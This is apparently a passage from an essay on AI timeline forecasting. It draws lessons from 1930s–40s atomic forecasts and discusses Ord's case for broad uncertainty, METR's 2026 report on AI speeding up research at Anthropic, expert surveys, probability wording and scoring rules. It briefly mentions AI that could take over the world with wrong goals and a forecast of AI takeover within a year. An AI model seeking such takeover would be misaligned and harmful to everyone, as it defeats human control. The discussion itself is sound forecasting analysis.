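Even a perfect record of the loss would not show how far away transformative AI is. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the loss curve. Physicists could similarly use Aston's atomic weights to calculate accurately how much energy a nuclear reaction would release, but not to determine whether anyone could make the reaction spread. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a forecast that people can at least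 check.

The trends help most with the next year or two, and even then a forecaster has to allow for a sudden change of pace. They are much better than anything atomic forecasters had in 1933, but AI forecasters still lack a definite product and an estimate of what it would take to build one, both of which Compton's committee had in 1941.

### Secrecy then and now

In 2020 Aird gave secrecy as a reason to doubt the comparison. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret, while AI research seemed to him, if anything, worryingly open. Kokotajlo replied that what mattered was how open the research would be when the most dramatic advances came, and he thought it would quite likely be closed by then. Kokotajlo has turned out to be closer to the truth, since the leading companies now have stronger models than the ones they sell and publish much less than they used to about how they train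 them.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to release its loss figures because competitors could see from them where it stands. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that companies rarely share such data, and he published Anthropic's curve in reply. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare evidence, from a closed company, that pretraining was still improving.

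Outsiders change their forecasts when they get such information. In November 2026, METR published a report assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share almost none of the relevant data, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Even so, Tom Davidson found that the speed-up was much larger than he had expected and shortened his timelines (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Davidson studies this question for a living, so his surprise is good evidence for the third premise.

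Secrecy around AI is still much weaker than it was around the Manhattan Project. Outsiders can test each new model as soon as a company releases it, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's testers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns that models are getting harder to measure. Two years and eight months passed between the first reactor and the bombing of Hiroshima, when the project was made public. OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026, and the public saw the figures nine months later, in November. But at the pace before February, the progress made in those months would have taken more than five years.

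## How to state uncertainty about transformative AI

In 2020 Toby Ord used Rutherford's remark to warn against trusting confident experts. His essay *Broad Timelines*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, makes a case for wide uncertainty about AI that does not depend on atomic history. Well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years and still do, so Ord thinks most of us should have a broad distribution rather than short or long timelines.

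### Ord's argument

Ord's own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He chose this threshold because most work to prepare for AI has to produce results before the world reaches it.

Ord cites experts whose forecasts are far apart. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median year for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts one of these views has to believe that the other man is very unlikely to be closer to the truth. Ord points out that if the two are equally good judges, the other man will be closer half the time.

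Suppose you trust two experts equally, and one's 80 percent interval for the arrival of transformative AI is 2027 to 2031 while the other's is 2040 to 2050. Your own 80 percent interval should then run from about 2027 to almost 2050, more than twice as wide as either of theirs. But you should give at most 10 percent to the years between 2031 and 2040, rather than spread your probability evenly, because neither expert expects transformative AI then.

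Ord adds that many individual experts are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In early 2026 he published a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converts this into American presidential terms: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 percent of the probability.

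Ord's distribution has a similar shape but is wider. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126.

Some of the disagreement he describes may come from definitions. Amodei and Erdil could both be right if brilliant AI systems exist in 2029 but companies still employ people to work remotely until 2045. Disagreement among experts is a good reason for a broad forecast, but their agreement doesn't always justify a narrow one, since the physicists who agreed with Rutherford in 1933 turned out to be wrong.

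### Forecasts from the second half of 2026

Many forecasters moved their forecasts earlier in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

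Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be so important. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, tripling the output from the same experiments takes nine times the labour. She estimates that the doubling would take 4 to 9 times the labour, and raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

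Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In the spring, Kokotajlo gave that milestone a 27 percent chance by 2028. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

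Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have shifted their forecasts too far. AI that is superhuman at AI research might still struggle to collect data about other kinds of work, and METR's report has no evidence on this. Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also finds the reported speed-ups implausible. He calculates that if AI made a company's researchers 7 times as fast, the company would sooner fire 98 percent of them than give up its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up only about 40 percent of their colleagues to keep its latest models, which he takes to imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare those models with GPT-5.2, so that figure excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

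A large panel of experts gave much later dates in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the 80 percent chance of agreement gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent.

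The panel may have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In another forecast, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80 percent of the time would be ones that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed in May.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on which experts are asked. At a February 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk, the middle half of 59 respondents gave median dates for AGI between about 2032 and 2037. Among 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the corresponding range was from about 2045 to after 2120, but that was for full automation, a stricter milestone.

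80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* looked at five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years but none seemed especially reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon; what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. In 1942, the heads of the American bomb programmes also expected results too soon.

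*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can grade this prediction, notes that the report does not define AGI.

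| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80 percent before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Aims for March 2028 |
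| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Each row describes a slightly different event, and OpenAI's is a goal rather than a forecast. A company can sincerely aim for a date that it thinks it has only a 30 percent chance of meeting.

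### Three objections to broad timelines

A forecaster with a range of 3 to 100 years will rarely look wrong. Ord worries more that people who name a year will lose credibility when it passes, and he expects *AI 2027* to lose some this way. That is a good reason to avoid naming a single year, but it doesn't address the objection that wide ranges are hard to prove wrong.

Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI will come within five years. In March 2031, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64 if transformative AI has arrived and 0.04 if it has not, but it will be difficult to decide whether it has arrived. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can plan for even though they can't say exactly when they enter it. When a reader asked for measurable milestones, he replied that a precise one, such as automating 99 percent of remote jobs, would need a second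 forecast of how it relates to what matters. An imprecise definition is reasonable for planning, but it leaves nobody able to score his forecast. He could also publish a forecast of a measurable event.

The second objection is that broad timelines may lead people to ignore strong new evidence. Ord wrote his essay eight months before METR's report, and he acknowledged that forecasts had been getting shorter. Over five years, the expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had fallen from about 50 years to about 5. But his argument from disagreement gives no way to decide how much to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, and someone could respond to every new result by saying that the experts still disagree.

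A single result can change a broad distribution a lot. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within five years, and then see a result that is four times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by then as if it won't. Your estimate should rise to 50 percent. If you think the result is only one and a half times as likely, as Tadepalli might, your estimate should rise to 27 percent. People who disagree about METR's report mostly disagree about that ratio, so they should state their estimate of it.

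Forecasters also tend to allow for surprises in only one direction. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead thought the group's forecasting model was too confident that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030, and cut the chance from 70 to 60 percent. Eli Lifland also set his dates later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes. Three months later they were surprised in the other direction, by an acceleration they inferred from METR's report. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given it less than a 4 percent chance. If METR is right, that forecast gets a logarithmic score below −3.2, about as bad as a flat denial.

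Finally, officials might treat "nobody knows" as permission to do nothing. Ord replies with the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't assume it won't erupt just because some experts find it credible that it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to go away, since it will probably last until transformative AI is about to arrive. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for its early arrival, while some people work on projects that take many years.

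Ord is right that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, but his advice depends on his particular numbers as well as on the breadth of his distribution. He reasons that a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its value, because he gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of coming first. For someone who gives it a 65 percent chance of coming before 2028, the same book keeps at most 35 percent. Both people can have broad distributions, so an official who hears only that the range is wide doesn't learn the chance of transformative AI in the next five years, which this decision depends on.

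### What readers understand by "remote"

Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and it became clear that he meant 10 percent only when Rabi asked him. American and British intelligence agencies, by contrast, reserve "remote" for chances of up to about 5 percent.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found the same problem among his own staff. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what that meant, Kent said about 65 percent, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*.

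Defining probability words helps less than one might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" as at most 10 percent. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from the panel's reports. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentences included the numbers.

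Readers who know one scale can also misread a forecast that uses another. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent to American intelligence analysts, about 25 to 35 percent to British ones and anything up to 33 percent to climate scientists. A forecaster who writes "unlikely (about 10 percent by 2035)" avoids this confusion with a few extra words.

### Other practices from the atomic record

The Military Policy Committee's report of December 1942 is a good model, because it specified an event, three deadlines and a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI is similarly clear, and it establishes who decides the answer by asking whether most of the panel will agree. A conditional forecast should also include the probability that the condition will be met. If you give AI a 50 percent chance of reaching some milestone by 2028 without a slowdown, and think there is a 30 percent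 chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, your overall forecast should be 35 percent.

Einstein's mistake in 1934 was to conclude that because one method of releasing atomic energy would not work, no method would. Someone who doubts that today's language models can lead to transformative AI should give one probability for those models and another for all other methods. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 10 percent with current methods and 15 percent with methods that nobody has tried yet, and the two are independent, the total is 23.5 percent, most of it from methods the forecaster cannot describe.

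The Japanese navy committee correctly judged that Japan could not build a bomb during the war, but wrongly assumed the United States couldn't either. Employees of AI companies can make a similar mistake because they know their own work best. Tadepalli admits he had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a serious competitor before its models caught up in late 2026. If four companies each have a 20 percent chance of reaching some milestone by a given date, the chance that at least one does is 59 percent if their efforts are independent, and 20 percent if they all succeed or fail together. The true figure is probably in between because the companies use similar methods.

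In 1934, Lev Landau reportedly named the discovery that would change his mind about atomic energy. Few AI forecasters do this. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, Karpathy tried some new agents and reversed his opinion. His October forecast would have been more useful if it had included what kind of agent would convince him.

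Stating in advance how evidence would change a forecast also forces forecasters to be consistent. Suppose you give transformative AI a 20 percent chance by 2030, and would raise that to 40 percent if METR found a second company progressing at twice its old pace by the end of 2027. If you think there is a 30 percent chance of that finding, you would have to lower your estimate to about 11 percent if it doesn't appear. If you wouldn't lower it that far, your current estimate should already be higher than 20 percent.

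In November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences could forecast a bomb within three or four years because most of the remaining work was engineering. Lifland's group and Tadepalli disagree mainly about whether the same is true of AI. Wiblin also considers this unresolved, because AI does much better on tasks that a computer can check than on messy ones. He reports METR's rule of thumb that when a model succeeds at half of a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them and never completes another third, however many times it tries. A forecaster could reasonably give a narrow range of dates for automating programming and a broad one for transformative AI.

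### Rewriting a denial and a single-year prediction

The statements "Transformative AI is a remote prospect" and "AGI 2027" don't define the event they refer to, so a rewrite has to start by defining one. The first statement is invented, but it resembles many real ones. Here, both will refer to AI that most members of a panel chosen in advance judge to have doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly tries to turn Anthropic's statements into a forecast that could be proved wrong, and asks the company for intermediate predictions.

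Now suppose somebody asks both speakers what they meant. The sceptic explains that "remote" applied to the next few years and that 2045 is a different matter. The enthusiast explains that 2027 is the likeliest single year but far from certain. Their answers might look like this, with a rough reading of Ord's distribution for comparison:

| Forecaster | By the end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | 2031 to 2045 | Later or never |
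| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 1% | 5% | 29% | 65% |
| Enthusiast | 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Ord, approximately | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% |

The next table gives scores for the original statements and the rewritten ones. In it, "remote" counts as a 3 percent probability by 2045 and "AGI 2027" as 80 percent by the end of 2027. For the distributions, the Brier score is the average over three deadlines, the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2045. The logarithmic score uses the probability given to the period in which the event happened.

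| Forecast | Brier score if it comes in 2029 | Logarithmic score if it comes in 2029 | Brier score if not by 2045 | Logarithmic score if not by 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A remote prospect" | 0.94 | −3.51 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| "AGI 2027" | 0.64 | −1.61 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| Sceptic's distribution | 0.44 | −3.00 | 0.04 | −0.43 |
| Enthusiast's distribution | 0.07 | −1.05 | 0.44 | −2.30 |
| Ord's distribution, approximately | 0.27 | −1.90 | 0.13 | −0.92 |

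The first two rows each cover only one deadline, so comparing them directly with the others isn't fair. But "AGI 2027" gets the same score whether transformative AI comes two years late or at least eighteen years late, although the second error would be far larger. The enthusiast's distribution gets a different score in each case.

Ord's distribution comes second in both cases. It avoids the worst scores, but someone with good reasons for a narrower forecast would do better. If transformative AI comes in 2029, his average Brier score would be 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50 percent for every deadline.

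We can learn something from these forecasts before 2045. If 2027 ends without transformative AI, the original prediction will have failed and will give no guidance about 2028. The enthusiast's distribution would then imply a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, and the sceptic's would imply 5 percent.
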